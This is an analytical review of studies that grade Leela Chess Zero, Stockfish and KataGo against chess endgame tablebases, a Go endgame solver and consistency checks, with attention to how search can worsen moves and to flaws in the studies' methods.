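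Without search, the network erred eight times as often in the five-piece endgame as in the four-piece endgames. With 1,600 simulations, it erred more than sixty times as often, because search reduced its mistakes in the five-piece endgame by a factor of only 67. Haque concludes that errors increase strongly with the number of pieces. That is plausible, but she tested only one five-piece endgame and chose it partly because it contains positions that are difficult for humans. An easier one might have produced results closer to those for four pieces.

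### What the rates would mean over fifty moves

If every move has the same chance p of being a mistake, independently of the others, the chance of at least one mistake in 50 moves is

1 − (1 − p)^50

With the overall rates in KQRkq, this gives about 61% without search and 1.4% with 1,600 simulations. The rates for won positions, which apply to a player who starts with a win, give about 44% and 0.5%. The raw policy looks much less reliable over a whole endgame than its 98% accuracy suggests.

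Real mistakes aren't independent, however. The same pieces often stand on nearly the same squares two moves later, so if the network misjudges one position, it may well misjudge the next few. Some games will pass through several difficult positions while others avoid them, which lowers the share of games with a mistake. Suppose half of all games contain no difficult positions and the other half have twice the average error rate. The average error rate is still 1.857%, but only 42% of the games would contain a mistake over 50 moves.

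The sampled positions also differ from those in a game, since many let a player capture a queen immediately. No mistake was possible in nearly a third of the legal positions sampled, and the error rates exclude these. A game also doesn't have to stay in KQRkq for 50 moves, since exchanging queens leads to KRk, where the strong network made no mistakes.

A good defender could make Lc0 err more often by steering toward the positions it plays worst. The test cannot measure how often this would work, because Lc0 played only one move from each position. To measure how often Lc0 spoils a win, someone would have to play the endgames out against a tablebase.

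### Few positions, more errors

Haque grouped the positions by decision depth, roughly the distance to mate, and compared the error rate at each depth with the number of positions. Without search, the strong network erred more often at depths with few positions, even when mate was only a few moves away. This pattern appeared in all six four-piece endgames and in the five-piece endgame KQRkq.

This fits the expectation that training leaves more errors in rare positions. But she counted positions in the tables, and the program may reach some of them far more often than others during self-play. Positions at a depth with few examples may also be unusual in a way that makes them hard however often the network sees them. She suggests counting positions in the self-play games, which the project keeps as training data.

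Once the program searches, its mistakes no longer depend on how many positions have a given decision depth. With 400 simulations, mistakes in KQkr occur only at high decision depths. When mate is close, the search can reach it, so it matters less if the network has had little training on such positions. KQkq and KPkq are partial exceptions, with a few mistakes remaining at shallow depths.

The error rate doesn't reliably rise with depth either, though it tends to in KQRkq. Haque looked separately at the position with the longest win in that endgame, 131 single moves. White has a king on b2, queen on a8 and rook on a2, and Black has a king on c7 and queen on d2. White is in check and has four legal moves, all with the king. Moving to b3 or b1 wins, a3 draws and a1 loses.

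Lc0 chose b3 with and without search, and both the policy and the value estimates favored it from the start. The losing move a1 allows Black to mate immediately with the queen on c1. The search didn't detect this mate until simulation 1,276 because it had visited a1 only once before. The delay didn't affect the choice of b3. White would still have to find 65 more moves to win, which the test doesn't cover.

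### When search needs thousands of simulations

Search usually corrects a wrong policy quickly. In one KQkq position, Black can check on g1, which wins, or on a1, which only draws. The policy gives a1 a slightly higher probability, 0.1065 against 0.0974. But the value estimate is 0.3477 after the winning check and 0.0067 after the drawing one, so the search switches to the winning check after a few simulations.

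The correction takes much longer when the value estimates are wrong too. One example is the KPkr position where the network values a drawing king move above a winning one. White has the king on c4 and a pawn on c7, one step from promotion. Black has the king on a5 and a rook on b4, which gives check. These are the three king moves that Haque compares:

| King move | Result | Policy | Value estimate after the move |
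|---|---|---|---|
| c3 | draw | 0.3229 | 0.9144 |
| d3 | win | 0.2838 | 0.8501 |
| d5 | win | 0.2776 | 0.3855 |

Both outputs favor c3, so the search visits it most, and the program still plays it at 1,600 simulations. As the search looks further ahead, the average for d3 gradually improves, passing the average for c3 at about 6,000 simulations. c3 still has far more visits at that point, so the program doesn't switch to d3 until about 12,000 simulations.

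The forced mate takes 59 single moves. The pawn is about to promote, so most of those moves are probably spent winning with a queen against a rook. A search of 1,600 simulations is unlikely to reach a checkmate that far ahead, so it has to rely on the network's estimates for positions along the way.

### When search overrules a correct policy

In the positions above, the policy was wrong before the search began. Haque also found positions where the policy was right and the search replaced its move with a mistake. In one, White has a king on a3 and a pawn on d2, and Black has a king on b1 and a pawn on g7. Advancing the pawn to d4 wins, while moving the king to b3 only draws. The policy gives the pawn move a probability of 0.3563 and the king move 0.348, but the value estimate is higher after the king move (0.1457) than after the pawn move (0.1053).

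The win depends on a late trick. Both pawns promote to queens. White then gives three checks, the last from a1 along the bottom row, where Black's king stands between the two queens. The king has to step aside, and White takes the queen on g1.

The network evaluates the position after the decisive check, on the fifteenth half-move, at 0.9934, but it evaluates winning positions earlier in the line at close to 0, the value of a draw. The search starts reaching the good positions at around 2,200 simulations and chooses d4 from 2,700 onwards.

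A minimax search would raise the value of d4 to 0.99 once it established that Black cannot avoid this outcome. Monte Carlo tree search averages the new estimates with all the old ones. If the right move has averaged 0.10 over 1,000 visits and a wrong move averages 0.15, the right move needs 59 more visits, each returning 1.0, to overtake the wrong one. That isn't many, but the search first has to find the positions worth 1.0, and until then it spends most of its simulations on the wrong move.

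The policy can do little to prevent this, because its influence shrinks as a move gets more visits. Haque concludes that a long search follows the value estimates more than the policy. When those estimates are wrong across much of the tree, searching can give a worse move than not searching.

Her most extreme example comes from KQRkq. White has the king on d5, the rook on e7 and the queen on g1, and Black has the king on a8 and the queen on f5, giving check. White wins by moving the rook to e5 or the king to d4. Moving the king to c4, c6 or d6 only draws. The policy chooses the rook move, and the first value estimates support it. Then the search changes its choice three times:

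| Number of simulations | Leading move | Result |
|---|---|---|
| up to 36 | rook to e5 | win |
| from 37 | king to d6 | draw |
| from 3,753 | king to c6 | draw |
| after 80,187 | king to d4 | win |

The program would have done better to stop at 36 simulations than at any point during a later stretch of more than 80,000. Researchers call it *pathology* when looking further ahead makes a decision worse. Here the network evaluates the position right after the rook move accurately enough to rank that move first. The search then goes wrong because the network's estimates for later positions are too low after the winning moves, too high after the drawing ones, or both. Averaging doesn't cancel these errors, because most of them favor the same move.

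### How common these positions are

Haque lists all the positions where the policy was right and the searches with 400, 800 and 1,600 simulations were all wrong. There are 19 in the four-piece endgames, 17 in KPkp and two in KPkr, so the raw policy would have avoided at least a fifth of the 89 mistakes left at 1,600 simulations. The KQRkq sample contains another 27, out of about 230 mistakes. Search is still far better than the raw policy alone, because 1,600 simulations corrected more than 47,500 of the policy's mistakes in the four-piece endgames.

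Only ten of the 17 KPkp positions are distinct, because 14 of the 17 form seven pairs in which one position is the other with the colors exchanged and, in some cases, also mirrored from left to right. The KPkp counts therefore include some errors twice, and the same may be true of KQkq and KRkr, where both sides also have the same pieces. This should hardly affect the error rates, because the positions without mistakes appear twice as well.

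Haque writes that deep search eventually overcame such errors in the three- and four-piece endgames. The direct evidence is thin, since she describes longer searches for only two four-piece positions where all the standard searches failed, and for one KQRkq position. The program eventually found a winning move in all three.

In a tournament, Lc0 would probably have found the correct moves in these three positions quickly. Leela Chess Zero's notes on the thirteenth season of the Top Chess Engine Championship, played in 2018, report a speed of about 22,000 positions per second. At that rate, 80,187 simulations take less than four seconds. T60's networks are larger and would be slower on the same hardware, but even the hardest of the three positions would need only a small fraction of the time available for a normal tournament move. Lc0's error rates at 1,600 simulations are therefore probably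 much higher than in a serious game.

### Whether T60 learned only from results

It's tempting to treat these error rates as a measure of what a program can learn from the results of its own games. Haque describes the T60 networks as trained by self-play, as in AlphaZero, and the project uses "Zero" in its name to mean that it gave the program no human knowledge beyond the rules. But T60's training differed from AlphaZero's in at least one important way. According to crem, the value estimate learned from a mixture of the game result and the average value that the search had found after the move. If z is the result, q is the search's value and λ is the weight given to q, the target has the form

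(1 − λ)z + λq

crem doesn't give the weight. With λ = 0.25, say, a won position that the program carelessly drew might have z = 0 and q = 0.9. The target would be 0.225 instead of 0, so one bad game would do less harm. This should help most in rare positions, where there are few other games to correct it. The disadvantage is that q depends on the network's own estimates. If the network misjudges a whole group of positions, as it seems to in the KQRkq example, part of that error returns in the training target.

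It is also unclear whether the developers corrected T60's game results with tablebases before training. The rescoring experiment that Leela Chess Zero described in 2018 was part of an earlier run, test30. A poster in the forum thread *Leela endgame training* blamed the corrections for the test30 networks' tendency to shuffle their pieces and start converting a win only when the 50-move draw was near.

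The evidence for T60 is inconclusive. The list of changes that crem posted at the start of the run doesn't mention tablebases, but crem warned in the same post that the developers might add improvements partway through. In April 2020, while T60 was running, a user of the project's mailing list asked for all training games to be checked with seven-piece tables, evidently believing that the project wasn't already doing so.

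A year later, Leela Chess Zero's *Joking FTW, Seriously* (2021) described the project's "rescorer", a program that processes training data and requires Syzygy tables. So the developers were able to use the tables to correct T60's results while the run was still going, but the post doesn't say whether they did.

The test30 corrections used tables for up to five pieces, which cover the endgames Haque tests. If T60's games went through the same process, the network learned partly from the answers she later used to grade it. It would have seen exact values only for positions that occurred in self-play, and the policy would have benefited only indirectly. The low error rates would then be weaker evidence about self-play on its own, but still good evidence of how well the finished program plays these endgames.

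Leela Chess Zero switched in 2022 to the *transformer*, the kind of network that large language models are also based on. The project's *Networks and Runs* lists T60 among the older runs and names BT4-it332 as the network the project sends to engine competitions. Haque's error rates shouldn't be applied to BT4-it332 without a new test. Her method would work for that network with little change, because it needs only a move from each position and the tablebases already contain the answers.

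## Stockfish and Leela Chess Zero compared on the same endgames

Haque tested only Leela Chess Zero, so her error rates don't show whether another strong engine would make fewer errors in the same endgames. Sadmine, Husna and Müller (2023), in *Stockfish or Leela Chess Zero?*, tested Stockfish 15.1 and Lc0 0.29 on the same positions. Without search, Lc0 made fewer mistakes overall. But its lead in won positions depends on how the results from different endgames are combined, and the paper leaves out details about both engines that matter for interpreting the result.

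### Mistakes without search

The test covered four endgames with three pieces, seven with four and six with five. In the five-piece endgames, White has two pieces and Black has a pawn. Sadmine and colleagues tested all the three- and four-piece positions they generated, but only a random 1% of those with five. They skipped lost positions and counted mistakes as Haque did. These are the shares of positions in which each engine made a mistake:

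| Endgame | Won: Stockfish | Won: Lc0 | Drawn: Stockfish | Drawn: Lc0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQkb | 0.11% | 0.38% | 0.38% | 0.24% |
| KQkq | 1.93% | 1.57% | 0.69% | 0.52% |
| KQkr | 0.96% | 0.79% | 9.65% | 4.60% |
| KRkr | 1.63% | 0.23% | 0.86% | 0.39% |
| KPkp | 1.60% | 1.82% | 3.38% | 1.44% |
| KRkp | 3.56% | 1.17% | 4.12% | 3.14% |
| KQkp | 0.46% | 0.82% | 1.47% | 0.94% |
| All four-piece | 1.57% | 0.93% | 1.36% | 0.81% |
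| KQBkp | 0.40% | 1.14% | 0.09% | 0.62% |
| KQNkp | 0.62% | 1.04% | 0.19% | 0.78% |
| KQRkp | 0.26% | 1.14% | 0.54% | 3.44% |
| KRBkp | 0.92% | 1.29% | 1.35% | 1.16% |
| KRNkp | 1.49% | 1.78% | 1.77% | 2.19% |
| KBNkp | 4.34% | 3.36% | 7.50% | 3.55% |
| All five-piece | 1.40% | 1.66% | 2.61% | 1.86% |
| All, including three-piece | 1.47% | 1.32% | 1.67% | 1.07% |

In the three-piece endgames, Stockfish made 19 mistakes, all in KQk, while Lc0 made 173 in KQk and 23 in KRk. The other two endgames, KBk and KNk, are always drawn, so neither engine could make a mistake in them.

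Lc0's clearest advantage is in won KRkr positions, where Stockfish erred seven times as often. Stockfish's clearest advantage is in KQRkp. KBNkp was the hardest five-piece endgame for both engines, and it accounts for 62% of Stockfish's five-piece mistakes. Neither a bishop nor a knight can force mate alone, so White usually can't win after losing either piece, whereas with a queen and a rook, White can often lose the rook and still win. Some of the difference between endgames therefore comes from how many of the available moves are mistakes, but Sadmine and colleagues don't report how often a random move would be one.

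The bottom row counts the 1% sample of five-piece endgames as if it were the complete set. If each sampled position counted a hundred times, to represent the positions left out, Stockfish would have the lower error rate in won positions, at 1.40% against 1.65% for Lc0. Lc0 would still have the lower error rate in drawn positions.

Sadmine and colleagues also conclude that wins are easier for Stockfish and draws are easier for Lc0. This holds for the combined totals but not for the four-piece or five-piece endgames separately. Both engines made fewer mistakes in drawn positions when there were four pieces and in won positions when there were five.

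### Attacked pawns

In eight endgames where Black has only a king and a pawn, Sadmine and colleagues checked whether White was attacking the pawn. A human player would usually take an attacked pawn and leave Black with a bare king. In won KQRkp positions (king, queen and rook against king and pawn), White was attacking the pawn in 87% of the positions where Stockfish made a mistake, compared with 57.5% of those where it moved correctly.

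These shares imply that, in this endgame, Stockfish erred in about 0.39% of positions with an attacked pawn, compared with 0.08% of those with a safe one. The paper doesn't list the moves, so the cause is hard to identify. Stalemate is one possible cause, since taking the last pawn can leave Black's king without a legal move. Counting how many of the wrong moves captured the pawn would test this.

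The pattern doesn't hold in most of the other endgames. In KQBkp, for example, the pawn was under attack in 48.6% of Stockfish's mistakes and 52.6% of its correct moves, so mistakes were slightly less common when the pawn was under attack.

Stockfish made fewer mistakes than Lc0 with the last pawn under attack in five of the eight endgames. Sadmine and colleagues conclude that Lc0 makes fewer such mistakes, but their figures show only that they are a smaller share of Lc0's total than of Stockfish's. In KQRkp the share for Lc0 is 51%. Because Lc0 made far more mistakes in total, it still erred with an attacked pawn about 5,400 times, compared with about 2,100 for Stockfish.

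### A small search, and how bad the mistakes were

Sadmine and colleagues then let both engines search 400 nodes, or positions, in won KRkr, drawn KQkr, and won and drawn KRkp. Both engines made far fewer mistakes and the gap between them narrowed, though Lc0 stayed ahead. The researchers chose these cases because the engines had differed so much in them. Lc0 had led in all of them, so the test can't show whether Stockfish would keep its lead in an endgame like KQRkp.

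Giving both engines the same number of nodes also differs greatly from match conditions. Stockfish's documentation describes engines of its kind as evaluating millions of positions per second, so 400 nodes would take it less than a millisecond. Lc0's larger network takes much longer per position, so Stockfish would examine many more positions in a match with equal time.

To compare how serious the mistakes were, Sadmine and colleagues calculated the average *centipawn loss*, which is how much a move lowers an engine's evaluation, in hundredths of a pawn. In four-piece positions where only Lc0 erred, the average was −408, with a standard deviation of 1,739. Where only Stockfish erred, it was 282, with a standard deviation of 1,476. They take this as a sign that Lc0 evaluates its mistaken positions more accurately.

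With such a large spread, the average is a poor measure of a typical mistake. If 95% of the wrong moves lost nothing and 5% lost 8,000 centipawns, the average loss would be 400 and the standard deviation about 1,744, almost the same as Lc0's figures. Testing more positions would make the average more precise, but it would still depend on a few very large scores.

It is also unclear why the two averages have opposite signs and which engine supplied the scores. If each engine scored its own moves, the units may not match. According to the release notes for Stockfish 15.1, an evaluation of +1 now means a 50% chance of beating an equally strong opponent, rather than an advantage of one pawn. The tablebase already shows exactly how each mistake changes the result, such as from a win to a draw, without relying on either engine's scale.

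### How Stockfish chose a move without search

Sadmine and colleagues compare the "raw policies" of the two engines, but Stockfish's network outputs only an evaluation, not a policy. They don't explain how they obtained a move from it without search.

They may have evaluated the position after every legal move and picked the best move, or they may have run Stockfish's shortest search, which looks one ply ahead. In Stockfish's 2022 source code, a search that reaches its depth limit continues with a *quiescence search*, which mainly follows captures until the position is calm enough to evaluate.

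Both methods would give Stockfish the position after each move, while Lc0's policy ranks the moves from the current position alone. This difference could help explain the three-piece results, since it is easier to detect that Black can take the queen once the queen has moved.

Direct evaluation could also put Stockfish at a disadvantage. In *NNUE — Newbie Questions*, jdart recommends training this type of network with an option that skips captures and positions where the king is in check. A network trained this way depends on the search to deal with captures first. If Sadmine and colleagues evaluated every position directly, they would have tested it on many positions it had not learned to judge.

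A fairer comparison would use Lc0's value estimates in the same way, by evaluating the position after each legal move and choosing the move with the best value. Haque's examples show that this move can differ from the policy's top-ranked move.

### Did Stockfish choose weaker moves on purpose?

Sadmine and colleagues used a rating of 2850 for both engines to give them similar strength. They describe this as the highest rating available for Stockfish, but it is the top of a scale for weakening the engine. According to Stockfish's documentation, some rating lists put version 15.1 above 4000 at full strength.

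Stockfish's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the rating option, UCI_Elo, makes the engine choose suboptimal moves by design. The option has an effect only if the user also turns on UCI_LimitStrength, and Sadmine and colleagues don't say whether they did. If they did, the setting may have caused some of the mistakes; otherwise Stockfish played at full strength.

The 2022 source code shows how much difference this could make. It first converts the rating into a skill level:

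level = ((2850 − 1346.6) / 143.4)^(1/0.806) ≈ 18.5

The handicap is active below level 20, so it would apply here. Stockfish then compares at least four candidate moves, if there are that many, and adds a bonus to each move's score s:

bonus = (w(t − s) + d·r) / 128

- t is the score of the best move;
- w is 120 minus twice the level, or about 83;
- d is the difference between the best and worst candidates, but at most one pawn;
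- r is a random whole number from 0 to 82, drawn separately for each move.

The engine plays the move with the highest total. If one candidate scores a pawn below the best move and the others are much worse, the engine will still choose that candidate about 11% of the time. It will never choose a move more than about 1.8 pawns below the best, whatever the random numbers are.

The handicap therefore wouldn't make Stockfish miss a win when it scores the winning move far above the alternatives. It could make Stockfish miss one when the winning and drawing moves have similar scores, but those are also the positions where Stockfish is most likely to make mistakes without the handicap. Stockfish's perfect result in KRk doesn't show that the handicap was off, because losing the rook should lower its evaluation by much more than 1.8 pawns.

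The handicap could also affect the 400-node test, since Stockfish would have to divide its search among at least four moves. *Useful data*, a page from the project's wiki, reports that searching four lines weakens version 15.1 by about 199 Elo points in fast games, but it doesn't cover searches as small as 400 nodes.

Even with the handicap on, the two engines may not have been equally strong. According to the Stockfish 14 instructions, the developers calibrated its rating scale on games with 60 seconds per player plus 0.6 seconds per move. A rating from such games doesn't measure the strength of an engine that plays without search. Sadmine and colleagues don't explain how they set Lc0 to a rating of 2850 or which scale they used.

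Anyone repeating the test should report both options. The engine still included the handicap in July 2026, when Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20260710-1817* (2026) recorded a fix for a crash that the handicap could cause when used with tablebases.

### Why Lc0 did worse than in 2021

Lc0 made many more mistakes in this study than Haque's strong network did without search:

| Endgame | Haque: positions | Haque: mistakes | 2023 study: positions | 2023 study: mistakes |
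|---|---|---|---|---|
| KQk | 20,743 | 0 | 20,977 | 173 |
| KRk | 24,692 | 0 | 24,755 | 23 |
| KQkq | 2,055,004 | 3,075 | 2,228,251 | 21,396 |
| KRkr | 2,429,734 | 252 | 2,677,696 | 9,150 |
| KPkp | 4,733,080 | 20,884 | 569,812 | 9,437 |

In KRkr, Lc0 made 36 times as many mistakes as Stockfish in only 10% more positions. Haque had removed positions where no mistake was possible, which would normally raise her error rates, so this difference in method can't explain the gap.

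The positions tested may explain part of the difference in pawn endgames. The 2023 study by Sadmine and colleagues has only about an eighth as many KPkp positions as Haque's. Sadmine and colleagues report using horizontal, vertical and diagonal mirroring to generate positions more efficiently. When there are pawns on the board, only left-right mirroring produces an equivalent position, because pawns move in one direction. Sadmine and colleagues don't say whether they handled pawn endgames separately. But in KQk and KRk, the two studies tested almost the same number of positions, and Lc0 still did worse.

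The most likely explanation is that Sadmine and colleagues used a weaker network than Haque's strong one. Their paper names the program, Lc0 0.29, but not the network it ran. Haque's strong network was rated 3062 on the scale of its training run. If Sadmine and colleagues chose one rated 2850 on that scale, it would have come from an earlier stage of the run. Their network's overall error rate with four pieces, 0.88%, falls between the 10% of Haque's early network and the 0.23% of her strong one. The KQk result fits less well, since even Haque's early network made only 109 mistakes there.

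The choice of network also affects the comparison with Stockfish. Sadmine and colleagues conclude that Stockfish is at least as good as Lc0 in every three-piece endgame, but Haque's strong network made no mistakes in KQk or KRk. That network might also have reduced or reversed Stockfish's lead in some five-piece endgames.

### What the two networks learned from

Stockfish's network learns from a weighted average of evaluations and game results, mainly the evaluations. Leela's T60 run also used a weighted average of the two, but Stockfish's evaluations can come from a different network. jdart explains that a setting called lambda (λ) gives the weight of the evaluation, from 0 (results only) to 1 (evaluations only). In 2022, Stockfish's developers trained a network with λ falling from 1.0 to 0.75, according to the notes reproduced in Next Chess Move's *Update default net to nn-3c0054ea9860.nnu*.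 Version 15.1 came out later that year with a newer network. That network was probably trained with the same settings, because Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20221221-0614* (2022) lists them again that December and describes the previous network's training as effectively the same.

Even at the end of such training, the game result makes up only a quarter of the target, and evaluations make up the rest.

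Many of those evaluations came from Leela. Stockfish 14's developers combined billions of positions evaluated by Leela with billions evaluated by Stockfish. In *The importance of open data* (2021), the Leela Chess Zero project welcomed an earlier Stockfish network trained on the same data as its own. The 2022 network also used a mixture of Leela and Stockfish data, with added positions from Fischer random chess, in which the pieces start on shuffled squares.

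The two engines' value targets are thus more alike than their designs suggest. The larger difference is that only Lc0 trains a policy.

Some of Stockfish's training data also contained exact results from tablebases. Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20211129-1156* (2021) lists T60 games that a contributor had corrected with seven-piece tablebases, and Next Chess Move's *Dev Builds » 20211222-1002* (2021) shows that the next network used them too. The 2022 network built on the project's previous best data, so version 15.1 may have learned from these corrections, which would cover every endgame in the 2023 study.

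The study can't show whether any of this caused the differences in mistakes. Besides their training targets, the networks differ in size, structure and data, and the test may have handicapped only one engine. To isolate the effect of the target, researchers would have to train the same network twice on the same positions, once on game results and once on evaluations, and compare the mistakes.

### Nearly exact evaluations in drawn endgames

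In *Which engine is best in winning drawn tablebases endgames?*, posted on the TalkChess forum in June 2026, Blass (2026) complains that Stockfish may evaluate drawn endgames too accurately to be useful against weaker opponents. Blass suspects that it often scores these positions 0.00 even without tablebases, which would give it little basis for choosing draws that are hard for the opponent to hold. Another contributor thinks Stockfish's search will still tend to favor moves that lead to such draws in practice.

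Neither offers a test. Counting mistakes against a tablebase wouldn't settle the disagreement, because every move that keeps the draw counts as correct. One could instead have both engines play the same drawn positions against a weaker opponent without tablebases and count how often each wins.

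## KataGo against an exact solver, and checks that need no exact answer

Chess has endgame tablebases because captures leave fewer and fewer pieces on the board, whereas a Go board fills up during play. Two players take turns placing black and white stones on the points of a grid, usually 19 by 19, and capture a group of stones by occupying every empty point next to it. Under Japanese rules, players score a point for each empty point they surround and each stone they capture. White's score also includes a fixed adjustment, called *komi*, which usually makes up for Black moving first. Haque and colleagues explain that Go endgames never get small enough to tabulate, so researchers can solve only very small boards and endgames with a special structure.

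Husna (2024) tested KataGo on endgames of this kind in *Analyzing KataGo*. She and Martin Müller also published the main results in a shorter paper, *Analysing KataGo*.

### Solving an endgame area by area

Late in a game, stones that neither player can capture may divide the unfinished parts of the board into separate areas. A move in one area then affects the others only by using up a turn. Müller's solver takes advantage of this with a method called *decomposition search*:

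1. Find the safe stones, which the opponent cannot capture, and the territory they enclose. Those points are settled.
2. Treat each connected group of remaining points as a separate area.
3. In each area, list every possible sequence of local moves. This includes sequences in which one player moves twice in a row, because the opponent may be playing elsewhere.
4. Score the final positions and work backwards to find the value of the area.
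5. Compare how much each available move improves the player's position, and play the best one.

The value of an area usually depends on who moves there first. In combinatorial game theory, the mathematics of games that split into independent parts, this value is written as {b | w}, where b is the value after Black moves and w is the value after White moves. An area worth {4 | 0} gives Black four points if Black moves first and none if White does. Either side of the bar can also contain another such pair, or several options.

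Here is an invented endgame with four areas:

| Area | Black's points if Black moves first | Black's points if White moves first |
|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | 0 |
| B | 5 | 3 |
| C | 1 | 0 |
| D | 2 if White answers, 12 if Black moves there again | 0 |

It is Black's turn. Area B offers Black five points, but Black gets three of them even if White moves there first, so moving first gains only two. A move in A gains four. The best move is in D, which is worth {{12 | 2} | 0}. White has to answer to prevent the 12 points, so Black gets two points there and also has the next turn. Black then plays in A, White in B and Black in C, which gives Black 2 + 4 + 3 + 1 = 10 points.

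If Black starts in A, White plays in D, and Black ends up with 4 + 0 + 5 + 0 = 9. Starting in B or C leads to 8. If Black needs ten points to win, only the move in D is correct.

The improvement a move makes is called its *incentive*. In the example, the move in D has the best incentive, so the solver can play it without looking further. Sometimes which of two incentives is better depends on the other areas. The solver then runs a minimax search over only the moves that are still candidates. It can solve endgames that last more than 60 moves, which is far too long for a search of the whole board.

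### How often KataGo found a correct move

Elwyn Berlekamp and David Wolfe published 22 endgame problems of this type in *Mathematical Go* (1994) and checked by hand that the areas were independent. White moves first in all of them and wins by half a point with perfect play, so a one-point mistake loses the game. Müller's solver needs boundaries that a program can prove safe, so Husna also used modified versions with such boundaries and the same endgame values.

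Husna created two larger sets of positions with the solver. For the first, the solver played one perfect game from each of nine modified problems, which produced 126 positions. The second comes from problem C.11, which has 29 areas. She took simpler versions of the problem in which most or some of these areas are already settled, and perfect play from those produced 371 positions.

KataGo chose one move in each position. Husna used a strong network and a much smaller, weaker one, and averaged five runs because KataGo's choices can change from one run to the next. A *visit* is roughly what other programs call a simulation. These are the shares of correct moves:

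| Test set | Positions | Weak network, no search | Strong network, no search | Weak network, 100 visits | Strong network, 100 visits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original problems | 22 | 40.0% | 58.2% | 43.6% | 73.6% |
| Modified problems | 22 | 35.5% | 61.8% | 40.9% | 77.3% |
| Perfect games | 126 | 78.4% | 94.3% | 84.0% | 98.3% |
| C.11 subsets | 371 | 95.8% | 99.6% | 97.4% | 99.7% |

A search of 100 visits helped the strong network solve about three more of the 22 original problems, but it helped the weak network little.

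The two larger sets are much easier. Most of the original and modified problems have only one or two winning moves, while positions in the larger sets often have between four and ten. The endgames also get smaller as the solver plays them out. Husna doesn't report how often a random move would be correct, so the percentages for different sets can't be compared directly.

The larger sets also count some errors that the chess audits would ignore. In roughly half of the positions in a perfect game, it is Black's turn and Black is already losing by half a point. A wrong move there loses another point but doesn't change who wins. In one game from the C.11 set, for example, KataGo played Black and lost by 1.5 points when it could have lost by 0.5.

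Husna also checked whether KataGo found the move with the best incentive. In 345 of the C.11 positions, one incentive is better than all the others. Without search, the strong network chose a correct move in all of them, but it chose the move with the best incentive in only 72.8%. The other correct moves did no harm in these positions, but passing over the best incentive could lose a point on a board with more unsettled areas.

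### Matches against the solver

Husna then let KataGo play White against the solver from 120 of the perfect-game positions, leaving out the smallest endgames. KataGo kept the win in 109 games, or 90.8%. The solver won all 120 when it played White. From the C.11 positions, KataGo won all 333 games. KataGo searched 100 visits per move in these matches according to Husna's thesis, but 500 according to *Analysing KataGo*.

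The success rate is lower than the 98.3% for single moves, probably because White often has to find several correct moves in a row. The 11 losses may reflect fewer than 11 different weaknesses, because many of the starting positions come from the same perfect game and KataGo may have reached the same difficult position from several of them. An opponent that chose moves KataGo finds hard to answer might have won more games. The solver chooses moves that lose as few points as possible, regardless of how hard they are for KataGo to answer.

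### More search, and a problem KataGo never solved

In another experiment, Husna doubled the search ten times, from 100 to 102,400 visits. The weak network improved steadily but solved only about 60% of the original and modified problems at 102,400 visits. The strong network's success rate rose at first and then fell.

The fall is hard to interpret because each of the 22 problems is worth 4.5 percentage points, and Husna reports that success rates varied by 20% to 30% between runs. *Analysing KataGo* suggests that in several endgames KataGo finds a correct move partly by chance, even with a deep search. That seems to explain the fall better than a general tendency for search to make its play worse.

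In some positions, however, more search led to a worse move. In the modified problem C.11, KataGo chose a winning move, P9 (column P, row 9), after about 1,600 visits, but later switched to C5, which loses. KataGo gave both winning and losing moves a high chance of success, so the search had little basis for choosing between them. Haque found similar reversals in chess, where search sometimes replaced the policy's correct move with a wrong one.

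KataGo never solved the original problem C.3, where White's only winning move is K1. According to Haque and colleagues, the policy gives K1 a 10% probability and three losing moves 35%, 17% and 11%. Depending on the length of the search, KataGo chose J13, E5 or F11, all of which lose. F11 starts with a low probability, but after 25,600 visits almost all further visits go to it. Husna extended the search beyond 200,000 visits without finding K1.

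More search didn't help because the search needs some difference in value between the winning move and the losing ones, and KataGo's estimates provide almost none. KataGo puts White's chance of winning at about 30–34% for all these moves, while the exact answer is 100% after K1 and 0% after the others. Around 30% might be a reasonable forecast of how often White would win if KataGo played itself from this position, since White can so easily lose the half-point lead.

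### What the KataGo audit can show

Berlekamp and Wolfe's problems test an unusual skill. They contain many small areas of nearly equal value, and the winner has the smallest possible lead. In most games, a player who is ahead can lose a point in the endgame and still win. KataGo's success rate on these problems therefore doesn't estimate how often it spoils a win in ordinary play.

Strong human players find such positions difficult too. Husna recounts that Berlekamp once set up a plausible endgame, beat a Japanese champion from it, then switched colors and beat the champion again from the same position.

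*Analysing KataGo* reports that the program made mistakes in some simple endgames with long corridors of similar value, and that it often prefers to capture stones when another move is worth slightly more. Haque and colleagues give an example where even the strong network's policy makes this error in a simple position.

This weakness is more surprising because KataGo is trained to predict the final score and the owner of each point, as well as who wins. If White carelessly loses a point but still wins by 20, the result is the same, so a program trained only on results learns nothing from the mistake. KataGo's score target does change slightly, which should help it with the small differences that decide Berlekamp and Wolfe's problems, but it still missed many of them.

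A program trained on results alone might do worse, but Husna didn't test one. Her error rates reflect KataGo's whole training method, so they can't show how much it learned from results. The test sets are also too small to show which kinds of endgame cause the most errors. Husna and Müller propose building harder test sets by following a narrow winning line from the full C.11 problem, which would keep more of its areas in play.

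### Consistency tests in chess

Even without exact values, a researcher may know that two positions must be worth the same. Fluri, Paleka and Tramèr (2023), in *Evaluating Superhuman Models with Consistency Checks*, used this to test Leela Chess Zero. They compared evaluations in four situations:

- *Position mirroring*: White and Black exchange their pieces, and the other player is now to move. The player to move has the same prospects as before.
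- *Board transformations*: without pawns or castling rights, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference to the game.
- *Forced moves*: if a player has only one legal move, playing it cannot change the value.
- *Recommended moves*: if the engine's chosen move is as good as its evaluation claims, the evaluation should stay about the same after the move.

For the board transformations, they generated random positions with four pieces other than pawns on each side. The other tests used middlegame positions from master games. Leela searched 400 simulations per position and gave evaluations between −1 and +1. The table shows how often the two evaluations differed by more than a given amount:

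| Test | Positions | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 200,000 | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 400,000 | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 400,000 | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 400,000 | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions are rare, but some are serious. In one position from a master game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended moving a rook to e8. After that move, its estimate fell to 0%, because the move allowed White to mate.

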